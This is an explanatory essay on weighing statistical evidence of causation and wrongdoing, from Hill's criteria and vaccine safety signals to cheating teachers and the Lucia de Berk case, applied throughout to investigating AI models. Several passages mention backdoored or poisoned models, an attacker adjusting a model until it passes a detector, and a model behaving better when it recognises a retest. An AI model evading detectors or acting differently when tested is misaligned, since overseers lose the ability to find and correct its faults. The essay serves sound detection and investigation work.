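Hill put strength first because a strong association is harder to explain by other causes. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers. Any other habit that explained so large an excess would have to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers should easily find it. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most twice as often, and Hill thought it much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise was partly responsible for that excess. DeepSeek-R1's rate of insecure code for Tibet was only 1.4 times its baseline. Slightly harsher grading, or a harder mix of tasks left after refusals, could produce such a ratio.

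Hill also warned against dismissing weak associations. Few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium develop meningitis, but the bacterium does cause it.

### Where models differ from people

Epidemiologists can't assign people at random to smoke for thirty years, so Hill could expect experimental evidence only "occasionally". The engineers in the puzzle can run the same task hundreds of times with and without the region's name, changing nothing else. The strength of an association matters much less in a fair comparison, so a ratio of 1.4 from such a trial is good evidence that the name causes the extra insecure code, provided there are enough independent tasks and the grader can't see the region's name.

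Researchers could test what in the training made the model respond to the name by retraining it without the suspect data. Outsiders usually can't do that, so on this question they are in much the same position as Hill, who had to work from one population and its history.

Some of Hill's other viewpoints need care. A missing gradient would be weak evidence against poisoning, because backdoors often work either fully or not at all. Anthropic's poisoning study, for example, suggested that a backdoor appears once the number of poisoned documents passes a threshold. Plausibility is also a poor guide. Hill recalled a 19th-century essayist who found it ridiculous that a ship's passenger might blame his typhus on vermin, but lice do spread typhus. The idea that a model could pick up a fondness for owls from lists of numbers would have seemed just as ridiculous before Cloud and colleagues demonstrated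 it.

Studies can agree because they share the same error, so Hill gave much more weight to similar results from different methods. He described a study that asked patients awaiting surgery for a perforated ulcer about recent crises at home, and used hernia patients for comparison. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The hernia group would therefore contain too few people in crisis, and repeating the study in the same way would repeat the error. Likewise, another 30,000 programs from the same 50 tasks, marked by the same model, would reproduce any bias in the tasks or the marking.

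### How much evidence for which action?

At the end of the lecture, Hill said that scientists should judge evidence on its merits, regardless of the consequences of their conclusion, but that someone deciding what to do may also consider what would happen if that conclusion were wrong.

Hill described three levels of evidence for action. "Relatively slight" evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because if the drug turned out to be harmless, the patient and the drug industry would survive the restriction. Fair evidence might justify replacing a factory oil that probably caused cancer with one that didn't. Hill wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people burn a fuel they disliked in their homes, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed. Even then, he did not require every detail to be settled or every critic to be answered.

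Hill may have underestimated the harm of restricting the drug, since a woman with severe sickness and no other treatment would be much worse off without it. His argument still stands, but anyone who acts on it must find out what harm the action would do. The two vaccine decisions described below depended largely on that harm.

### Counting reports of side effects

Regulators learn about many side effects from reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. They can't calculate a risk from these reports because they don't know how many cases went unreported, but they can check whether one complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

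Suppose a database contains the following reports (the numbers are invented).

| | Liver injury | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = (12/400) / (1,000/100,000) = 3% / 1% = 3.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed that a signal should have at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated, and a value of 4 corresponds to a p-value just under 0.05. The new drug has a chi-squared value of about 16 and meets all three criteria.

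Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs in the British database and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, which suggests that the method finds real ones. Another 13% were probably due to the disease the drug was meant to treat. The remaining 17% needed further evaluation.

A regulator screens thousands of drug-reaction combinations, so it faces the multiple comparisons problem again. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a recent Japanese study, still uses the same three thresholds but corrects for the number of tests. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that thresholds set too low produce more false signals than reviewers can handle, while thresholds set too high delay or prevent the discovery of real harm. It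 advises organizations to measure how well a method performs on their own database. When a combination crosses the threshold, reviewers decide only whether to read the individual reports more closely.

False signals from statistical screening are worth tolerating because screening can warn of problems earlier. *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2010) describes an evaluation in which statistical screening found problems earlier than routine methods in about 54% of the cases with a clinically important reaction.

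The PRR depends on how often a drug's other side effects are reported, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of liver injury. If the new drug also caused a harmless rash that led to 800 more reports, liver injury would make up only 12 of 1,200 reports, or 1%, and the PRR would drop to 1, even though the drug was just as dangerous to the liver. Publicity can have the opposite effect and inflate a signal. For instance, anyone who collected complaints about AI-written code after CrowdStrike's announcement would probably receive more about Tibet because more people were checking.

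### RotaShield in 1999

The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea and vomiting in young children. By July 7, 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. All 15 recovered, but eight needed surgery to undo the fold.

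The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) knew that some infants would develop intussusception even without the rotavirus vaccine. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* multiplied the infants' time at risk by the normal rate and estimated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. The reports included 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, which was fewer than expected. But doctors report only some of the cases they see. If they had reported half, the true number would have been 22, which is more than expected.

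Two other sources also suggested a higher rate after vaccination. In the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California, the age-adjusted rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but that figure was based on a single case (confidence interval 0.7 to 50, p = 0.11). Minnesota had three cases within a week of vaccination, which gave a similar rate. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants, and that difference was not significant either.

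In July 1999, CDC wrote that the data "suggest but do not establish" a causal link, and recommended postponing the rotavirus vaccine until November. It was worried because three sources of data agreed, though none was conclusive. Waiting also carried little risk, because more data would arrive within months and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

Larger investigations later confirmed the risk. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives it as one or two extra cases of intussusception for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and RotaShield is no longer available in the United States. Requiring p < 0.05 before acting would have let vaccination continue in July.

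Stopping vaccination on the same weak evidence would have been much harder to justify in a country where rotavirus killed many children. CDC estimated that the disease killed about 20 young children a year in the United States but 600,000 worldwide.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause in 2021

On April 13, 2021, CDC and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) attributes the recommendation to six cases of a severe blood clot in more than 6.8 million doses, or fewer than one case per million doses.

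The cases were strikingly alike. All six patients were women between 18 and 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination. They all had clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The agencies also had an urgent reason to act. Heparin, the usual treatment for clots, might be dangerous for these patients, and the pause gave the agencies time to warn doctors.

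The pause lasted ten days, by which time investigators had confirmed 15 cases of clots with low platelets in 7.98 million doses. Three of the patients had died. The rate was 7.0 cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million among older women. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, compared these risks with the benefits of resuming vaccination. Over six months, they expected 26 more cases of clotting and 586 to 1,435 fewer deaths from COVID-19. At the death rate among the confirmed cases, about five of the 26 patients would die.

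The balance was much closer for younger women. A million doses would prevent an estimated six deaths and 297 hospital admissions among them, against seven expected cases of clotting. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults. The four dissenters wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

FDA's warning at the time called a causal link only "plausible". By December 2021, with 54 cases, FDA had concluded that the evidence supported a causal link. *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022) gives the grounds, most of which resemble Hill's criteria: the unusual combination of symptoms, the clustering in time after vaccination, a plausible mechanism, and the same syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology. The mRNA vaccines, which use a different technology, had shown no such link.

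In May 2022, after 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not get another one or would refuse it. The rate of 3.23 cases per million doses was slightly lower than in December. The risk was worth taking when the alternative was no vaccine, but hard to justify for people who could easily get a safer one.

FDA and CDC paused the vaccine, resumed it and restricted it without a detailed account of the mechanism, which came almost five years after the pause. *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT* (2026) reports that in people with certain gene variants, a mutation in antibody-producing cells can redirect an antibody from a protein in the vaccine's virus to one of the patient's own blood proteins. Investigators of an AI model's misbehavior hope to trace its cause in the same way.

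### Watching results as they arrive

Safety monitors don't want to wait for a fixed-size trial to finish if a vaccine is harming people. But if they calculate an ordinary p-value after every batch of data, each test increases the overall chance of a false alarm. Someone who tests ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time, rather than 5%.

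Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on the inspection of military supplies during the Second World War, devised a test that allows a look after every observation. It compares two possible failure rates. Suppose a company knows that a model normally writes insecure code 19% of the time, and wants to find out quickly if the rate has risen to 27%. It starts a score at zero and updates it after each program. The score is the log likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the results so far:

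- An insecure program adds ln(0.27/0.19), or about 0.351.
- A secure program adds ln(0.73/0.81), or about −0.104.

The company then chooses its error rates. If it accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real rise, the limits are

alarm: ln(0.90/0.01) ≈ 4.5

stop without an alarm: ln(0.10/0.99) ≈ −2.3.

At 4.5, the results are 90 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. Finding 56 insecure programs among 200 would be just enough to trigger the alarm. The test needs an average of about 200 programs to reach either limit if the true rate is 27%, and about 130 if it is 19%. A conventional trial with the same error rates would need about 340.

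The test works less well when the true rate lies between the two rates it compares. At 23%, the average step is almost zero, so the score rises and falls with no clear trend, and the test stops without an alarm more than 60% of the time. US vaccine monitors have addressed this with a version that compares the normal rate with whichever higher rate best fits the data. This lets them check each week for an increase of unknown size, but they need a higher alarm limit to keep false alarms equally rare.

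Wald's calculation also assumes that the company knows the 19% exactly and that the programs are independent. A stricter grader or a change in what customers ask for could set off the alarm even if the model hasn't changed.

### Which outputs did the phrase cause?

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, distinguishes general causation, which is whether something can cause a disease, from specific causation, which is whether it caused the disease in a particular person. Epidemiologists mostly study general causation, but a person who sues has to prove both.

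A simple formula seems to connect them. If RR is the relative risk, meaning the rate with the exposure divided by the rate without it, then the share of exposed cases that are extra is

(RR − 1)/RR.

In the DeepSeek result, the rise from 19% to 27.2% is a relative risk of 1.43. If the rise is real, the share of insecure programs for Tibet that are due to mentioning Tibet is 0.43/1.43, or about 30%. Of 1,000 programs for Tibet, 272 would be insecure. Of those, 190 would have been insecure anyway, and the other 82 are 30% of 272. Mentioning Tibet could therefore be a real cause of insecure code, even though any one insecure program was probably not due to it. If each rate came from 250 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 3% to 50%.

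When the relative risk exceeds 2, more than half of the cases among exposed people are attributable to the exposure, so some courts have asked for a doubling of the risk as proof that an exposure more likely than not caused a person's illness. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a legal blog post, quotes the American judge Jack Weinstein, who pointed out that a government agency may restrict a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", while a court needs a probability above 50%. In Britain, *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2021) reports that Supreme Court judges expressed differing views on the doubling test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a case whose outcome did not depend on it.

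When the relative risk is large enough, individual cases can be attributed to an exposure. Between 1948 and 1956, 13 Welsh nickel workers died of nasal cancer, where normal rates predicted 0.1 deaths. More than 99% of those deaths were beyond the expected number, so one could attribute almost any of them to the refinery without knowing which substance was responsible. For lung cancer, with 48 deaths against 10 expected, the figure was 79%.

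The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected that the formula does not give the probability of causation. The formula counts only extra cases, but an exposure can also contribute to cases that would have happened anyway. Suppose every worker in a factory would have developed a disease at 60, and a chemical brings it on at 58. The relative risk over a lifetime is 1, so the formula gives zero, even though the chemical made every worker ill two years early.

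The *Reference Manual* makes a similar point about earlier onset. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for separate periods after exposure. In the factory, this would reveal the excess between 58 and 60. But it can't generally show how many individual cases the chemical brought forward, because nobody can observe the same worker both with and without exposure.

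Greenland and Robins's objection applies to models too, since the formula assumes that the phrase never prevents a security hole. Mentioning Tibet might make the model write less secure code on some tasks and more secure code on others. If it caused holes in 150 of 1,000 programs and prevented them in 68, the number of insecure programs would still be 190 + 150 − 68 = 272, but 150 of those, or 55%, would be insecure because of the phrase. So even if both rates are exactly right, 30% is only the lowest share that fits them.

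The formula also averages over different cases. If most of the extra holes came from a few cryptography tasks, where the rate rose from 10% to 50%, then 80% of the insecure programs for those tasks would be extra, and the share for most other tasks would be close to zero. An epidemiologist can divide patients into smaller groups but has only one history per patient. Engineers can estimate the share for a single task by running it 500 times with the phrase and 500 times without it.

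The engineers still can't be sure whether the phrase made a particular program insecure. Models normally choose each word partly at random, so the engineers might try to recreate the run with the same random numbers but without the phrase. But removing the phrase changes the probability of every word that follows, and the result then depends on how the software turns random numbers into words. Two equally good ways of doing this could give the same failure rates but different answers about whether this program would have been secure without the phrase.

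## How do fraud investigators act on anomalies?

Fraud investigators also start from patterns that may have innocent explanations. A customer who pays $9,000 in cash into a bank account might be laundering drug money or might have sold a car. Financial crime law requires very little evidence for a bank to report such a payment, and much more for a court to punish anyone.

### Reporting on suspicion

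American banks must file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the council of US bank regulators (FFIEC), applies this duty to transactions totaling $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they may involve money laundering or another crime. "Has reason to suspect" covers a bank that should have been suspicious but wasn't. For other criminal violations, the minimum is $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect and $25,000 if it can't.

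Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 also uses the word "suspect". In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if they think there is "a possibility, which is more than fanciful," that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be firm or based on reasonable grounds. This is a lower standard than the deputy in *Kansas v. Glover* had to meet to stop a truck. *Da Silva* arose under an older law, but according to the Law Gazette's *Money laundering*, the same considerations are expected to apply to the 2002 Act.

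A weak suspicion can matter in court too, as in the case of Da Silva, a criminal defendant. But the prosecution had to prove to the criminal standard that she had the suspicion. According to the Law Gazette, suspicion is not enough on a charge of conspiracy to launder money, because the defendant must know or intend that the money comes from crime.

A suspicious activity report can harm a customer even though it isn't an accusation. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a British bank that asks for consent to make a suspicious payment may have to hold the money for seven working days, and for another 31 days if the authorities refuse. The bank generally can't tell the customer why the payment is delayed.

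Useless reports also take up investigators' time. Suppose banks file 10,000 reports, 200 of them about real crimes, and the police have time to follow up 1,000 chosen at random. They will find about 20 crimes. If banks then file another 10,000 reports that include only 20 more real crimes, and the police can still follow up only 1,000, they will find about 11. Good sorting would reduce the loss, but a bank that risks punishment for staying silent has little reason to hold back a weak report. Tanveer's scanner, which labeled every clean model "suspicious", would create the same problem for whoever has to examine the quarantined models.

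### Teachers who changed the answers

Every May, students in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test, and from 1996 poor results could put a school on probation. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms where a teacher or administrator had tampered with the answers. They had the students' answers from 1993 to 2000 but not the answer sheets, so they couldn't check for erasures.

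They used two indicators. One was an unusual swing in test scores. Students learn nothing from a faked answer, so a class with a cheating teacher should gain a lot this year and very little the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked the classes by their gains, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class ranked 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 1.71 out of a possible 2, while a class ranked 0.50 in both years scores 0.5.

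The other indicator was a suspicious pattern of answers. It combined four measures:

- how unlikely the class's most unusual block of identical answers was;
- how closely the students' answers agreed across the whole test;
- how much that agreement varied from question to question;
- how often students missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

An innocent class can look suspicious on either indicator, strange answers or large swings in scores. In ordinary classes the two were almost unrelated, like the independent errors of two backdoor scanners. But among the classes with the strangest answers, the share with large swings rose sharply, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that 1.1% to 2.1% of classrooms cheated on any given test, and that 3.4% to 5.6% cheated on at least one of the four tests in a year. Like the formula for extra cancers, this method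 estimates the number of cases without identifying them.

Researchers altered real students' answers by computer to test how often their method for detecting cheating would accuse the wrong teacher. The method caught between 50% and 60% of simulated cases in which a teacher cheated crudely, by correcting six answers for half the class. It flagged only 2% of simulated cases in which an excellent teacher achieved the same gain honestly.

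### Testing the classrooms again

In 2002, the head of Chicago's schools invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classrooms for a second test. In *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), they describe how they picked 117 classrooms in five groups and predicted how each group would do. The next year's scores did not exist yet, so they chose based on the 2002 score gains and answers. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave the students a different version and guarded the answer sheets.

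The table gives average results in points. A typical student gains about 15 points a year.

| Group | Classrooms | Prediction | Reading gain before the retest | Reading change on the retest | Math change on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | Large fall | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | Large fall | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
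| Anonymous tips | 4 | Large fall if the tip was right | 26.2 | −6.8 | Not tested |
| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | Little change | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | Little change | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) |

The last two groups helped rule out innocent explanations for the fall. Students may not have tried as hard on the retest, because staff had told them it didn't count. Classes chosen for very high scores also tend to do less well the next time, because luck contributed to some of those scores. But both explanations apply equally to honest classes with large gains, and those classes kept nearly all of their gains. None of them fell by more than 7 points in reading, while more than 80% of the most suspicious classes did.

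The retest also helped the economists judge their own clues. Long blocks of identical answers were poor predictors of a fall in scores, even though they look incriminating. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was a much better predictor. Someone reading a model's transcripts could make a similar mistake by giving the most striking passage the most weight.

The school district then investigated the 29 classrooms with the largest falls, checking for erasures and visiting the schools. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, the district fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. At each stage, it had sought more evidence before taking more serious action. Jacob and Levitt wrote in *To Catch a Cheat*, published in Education Next, that swings in scores alone would not justify even an investigation.

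A large drop in scores on the retest was strong evidence that somebody had inflated the original scores, but it didn't show who. Most teachers did not supervise their own students' tests, and at two schools the results suggested that administrators were responsible. The district needed the erasures and the visits to decide whom to blame.

The same design can work wherever investigators can repeat a test. They use the anomaly to choose whom to test, then run a new test on which the guilty and the innocent should get different results.

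### Harold Shipman

Investigators can't rerun a patient's suspicious death, so they have to look for other kinds of evidence. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), the Royal Statistical Society's guidance on such cases, discusses Harold Shipman, an English family doctor found guilty in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Investigators suspected he had killed as many as 250.

Other doctors had noticed how many of Shipman's patients died. The police investigated in 1998 but found too little evidence to bring charges. They later learned that someone had altered the wills of several patients in his favor. Investigators also found that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their records to make them look ill. An innocent doctor might have a high death rate, but would be very unlikely to leave this evidence.

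The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues have argued that monitoring death rates, which a health service could do with a running test like Wald's, would have raised the alarm years earlier. But monitoring would also flag innocent doctors, because a doctor who looks after several nursing homes will lose many patients, and chance alone will produce some alarms even if the monitors adjust perfectly for age and illness. If they monitor 30,000 doctors, one of whom is a murderer, and the test wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, they will flag about 30 innocent doctors and at most one guilty one.

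Such a list is worth having if it leads to a confidential check of medical records, but using it to suspend doctors would be indefensible. The Society's guidance adds that finding no supporting evidence in a search may be a strong sign of an innocent explanation. That depends on how good the search is, since the police did not find enough evidence against Shipman the first time.

### How a Dutch court got to 1 in 342 million

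Lucia de Berk was a Dutch children's nurse whose colleagues had gossiped about her difficult childhood and striking personality. After a child in her care died suddenly, hospital officials reviewed earlier deaths and resuscitations on her shifts and classed eight more as suspicious. A court convicted her in 2003, and after an appeal in 2004 she stood convicted of seven murders and three attempted murders. A court acquitted her in 2010 after a retrial.

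Henk Elffers, whom the prosecutor had asked for a statistical report, calculated how likely it was that so many incidents would fall on her shifts by chance. He assumed that an incident was equally likely on every shift, whoever was working. If a nurse works S of a ward's N shifts, and the ward has I incidents, the probability that exactly L of them fall on her shifts is

C(S, L) × C(N − S, I − L) / C(N, I),

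where C counts combinations. Adding this up for L and every higher number gives the p-value for each ward.

| Ward | De Berk's shifts | Incidents on her shifts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 142 of 1,029 | 8 of 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 1 of 366 | 1 of 5 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 58 of 339 | 5 of 14 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers multiplied the probability for the children's hospital by 27, because 27 nurses worked there and the same thing could have happened to any of them. That raised it to about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the results for the three wards together and got 1 in 342 million.

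The second multiplication was a mistake. A nurse with a perfectly ordinary record has a p-value of about one half on each ward. If she works on ten wards, the product is about 1 in 1,000, although nothing unusual has happened on any of them. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, recommend other ways to combine the results, including a standard method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher. For three p-values with a product of k, Fisher's method gives

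combined p-value = k × [1 − ln k + (ln k)²/2].

With Elffers's other steps unchanged, this comes to about 1 in 1.6 million. So the multiplication exaggerated the result by a factor of about 200, but correcting it would not have cleared de Berk.

The assumption that every nurse has the same rate of incidents distorted the result more. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, pooled the three wards and calculated a probability of 1 in 3.8 million under that assumption. When they let the rate vary from nurse to nurse, the probability rose to 1 in 49.

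Nurses' rates could differ for many innocent reasons. The nurse decides when to call a doctor, and a careful nurse may notice an emergency that a colleague would leave for the next shift. De Berk had strong evaluations and soon qualified for harder tasks. Around the same time, the hospital began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward.

Gill and colleagues' figure of 1 in 49 also depends on the assumption that, if two nurses are picked at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the other's rate. Nobody had measured whether real nurses differ that much. But a result that can change from 1 in 3.8 million to 1 in 49 because of an untested assumption is too fragile to support a conviction.

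### Counting incidents after choosing a suspect

Even a perfect formula could not have corrected the flaws in the data. Gill and colleagues report that investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, relabeled others without a clear reason, and relied heavily on the memories of people who knew she was under investigation.

In an invented example, a nurse works a fifth of the shifts on a ward, and 16 of its 80 deaths occur on her shifts, as expected by chance. Doctors who know that she is a suspect review the deaths. They call 12 of her 16 suspicious, but only 16 of the other 64. She was present at 12 of the 28 suspicious deaths, or 43%, which gives a p-value of about 0.005, but the excess is due entirely to the doctors' suspicion of her.

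The Royal Statistical Society recommends that experts who classify deaths not be told whether the suspect had access to the patient until they have recorded their conclusions. Forensic pathologists in the United States have strongly opposed such blinding in their routine work, because they think the circumstances of a death may always be medically relevant. Investigators can address much of this objection by giving the pathologist the patient's medical history and withholding only the staff roster.

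Elffers had also counted the cluster of incidents at the children's hospital as evidence against de Berk, although that cluster was what had made her a suspect. Meester and colleagues, two of whom testified for the defense, removed that hospital's data and corrected an error in her number of shifts. For the two Red Cross wards, they got a p-value of 0.022, which they call rather weak confirmation that more incidents happened on her shifts. Even that may overstate the evidence, because investigators had also gathered the Red Cross data when she was already a suspect.

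It was not clear that anything was wrong at the children's hospital. Elffers had started from the belief that the ward had far more incidents than expected. But the ward had even more two years earlier, when it had a different name, and the hospital's director had not told the investigators this.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even if 1 in 342 million had been correct, it would have been a p-value, not the probability that only chance was at work. Confusing the two in a criminal case is the prosecutor's fallacy, which Elffers did not commit. The first court concluded from his figures that a connection between de Berk's presence and the incidents was "highly probable". Meester and colleagues find this wording ambiguous, but say that the appeal court certainly committed the fallacy while two of them were testifying.

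To get from the evidence to a probability of guilt, one needs a base rate. The econometrician Aart de Vos started from odds of 1 in 100,000 that a nurse was a murderer and gave each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio:

- 7,000 for the 14 incidents on her shifts;
- 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood;
- 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion";
- 1/2 for the fact that she never confessed.

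Together these multiply the odds of guilt by 875,000, to 8.75 to 1, which is a probability of about 90%. De Vos concluded that she had at least a 10% chance of being innocent. Meester and colleagues object that nobody can justify such numbers, and the answer does depend heavily on them. For example, the Society's report calls the toxicology evidence weak, and if it had no value, the probability of guilt would fall to about 15%. Still, the calculation is useful because anyone who does it has to state assumptions that are hidden in a figure like 1 in 342 million.

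Ruling out chance would not have proved murder either. In Toronto, a nurse came under suspicion for a cluster of newborn deaths before anyone discovered that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have caused them. In England, a statistician found the date when deaths on another newborn ward began to rise, and a doctor recognized it as the day the hospital changed its milk formula supplier.

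The Society warns that hospital managers may find it easier to suspect one bad employee than to question their own staffing decisions, so it wants investigators to consult experts outside the hospital. An AI company has a similar reason to blame a saboteur rather than how it trained the model.

### Retesting models when attackers know the test

A suspect model is easier to investigate than a nurse because engineers can copy it and test it repeatedly on new tasks. If they found more security holes in its code for one region, they could write new tasks and repeat the trial with that region, some regions that had looked normal, and a few chosen at random. If the original gap was due to chance, it should shrink or disappear. If it persists, they can run the experiments that distinguish between possible causes. Chicago's retest worked because teachers had no access to the answer sheets. A model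 that recognizes a retest could behave better during it, so the new tasks should look like ordinary work.

Attackers can also adapt to a test. A criminal who knows about the $5,000 limit can split a large payment into smaller ones, so the American rule adds transactions together. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, a cheater who corrected six scattered answers for half the class, rather than a block of consecutive ones, was caught only 34% of the time. An attacker with a copy of a backdoor detector can do better by adjusting a model until it passes, as happened with the weight-based test.

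A fall in alarms after a detection method becomes public is hard to interpret. Jacob and Levitt saw early signs that cheating by teachers in Chicago declined in 2003. The threat of punishment may have worked, or teachers may have started to cheat more subtly. Retesting classrooms at random can help separate these explanations, because a cheater can't avoid random selection by staying below a threshold. But in 2002 Chicago retested only 24 random classrooms out of almost 7,000, so a careful cheater had about a 1 in 290 chance of being among them. A company that checks models could test a much larger share at random and keep some of its test tasks secret.

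## Why do courts and philosophers distrust bare statistics?

Chicago's schools could check their suspicions by retesting a classroom. A court often cannot get more evidence and must decide whether a number alone is enough to hold someone responsible.

In February 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. The bus didn't stop, she didn't get a clear look at it, and there were no other witnesses. She sued Rapid Transit, which ran the only bus line on that street and therefore most of the buses there. She lost at trial and on appeal. The state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favor her claim, but held that this was not enough. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, finds this puzzling, because a civil claim should succeed if it is more likely true than false.

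### When 99% is not enough

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe discussed the bus case in 1971, and others have simplified it since. Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, compares two versions. In one, a blue bus hits a car, and the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the blue buses in the city. In the other, a green bus hits a car, and two companies each run half of the green buses, but a witness who is right 75% of the time says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company. Most courts would reject the claim against the Blue Bus Company, while the claim against the Green Bus Company could succeed. Yet if courts found against the company in 100 cases of each kind, we would expect 20 wrong verdicts against the Blue Bus Company and 25 against the Green Bus Company.

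The witness's evidence doesn't hold up any better against contrary evidence, either. Suppose that in each case a new witness, also right 75% of the time, names the other company. The probability falls from 80% to 57% for the Blue Bus Company and from 75% to 50% for the Green.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented a similar case about gatecrashers. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) gives a version in which 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten of them bought tickets. The organizers sue one spectator, John. Nobody knows anything else about him, so the probability that he didn't pay is 99%. But the organizers could sue everyone on the same evidence, and a court that found against John would have to find against all 1,000 people, even though it knew ten of them had paid.

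Charles Nesson, another legal scholar, set the problem in a prison yard. In a common version, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one took no part. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) cites a survey that asked judges to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. More than two-thirds chose 95% or less. By that standard, a court could convict all 100 prisoners, because each is 99% likely to be guilty.

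Philosophers call this conflict the proof paradox: the probability meets the legal standard, but the verdict still seems wrong. These invented cases raise it more clearly than the conviction of Lucia de Berk, which relied on wrong figures, because everyone agrees that the figures in them are right.

### A causal link to the fact

Thomson thinks people want individualized evidence in such cases, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. In her example, a taxi causes an accident at night, and Red Cab operates six of the ten taxis in town. If a witness thought the taxi looked red, its being red would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain why one of them caused an accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection to the accident.

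Thomson argues that without a causal link between the evidence and the defendant's guilt, a jury that reaches the right verdict is just lucky. She imagines two men who independently try to kill a third with shotguns. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. Tice is certainly guilty of attempted murder, and the probability that he fired the fatal pellet is 95%. But a jury that convicted him of murder on that probability would be like someone who claimed to know that a friend holding five of the 100 tickets in a lottery would lose.

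Thomson accepts some statistics as individualized evidence. For example, if the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, that suggests the employer intends to discriminate. She counts them because that intention would explain both the statistics and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

If a witness is lying, the color of the taxi didn't cause the testimony, but a court with no reason to suspect the lie would still be right to rely on the testimony. This is a difficulty for Thomson's view, but she can answer it. She asks only that jurors be sure enough that a causal link exists, and how sure they must be depends on the standard of proof.

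### Would the evidence change if the claim were false?

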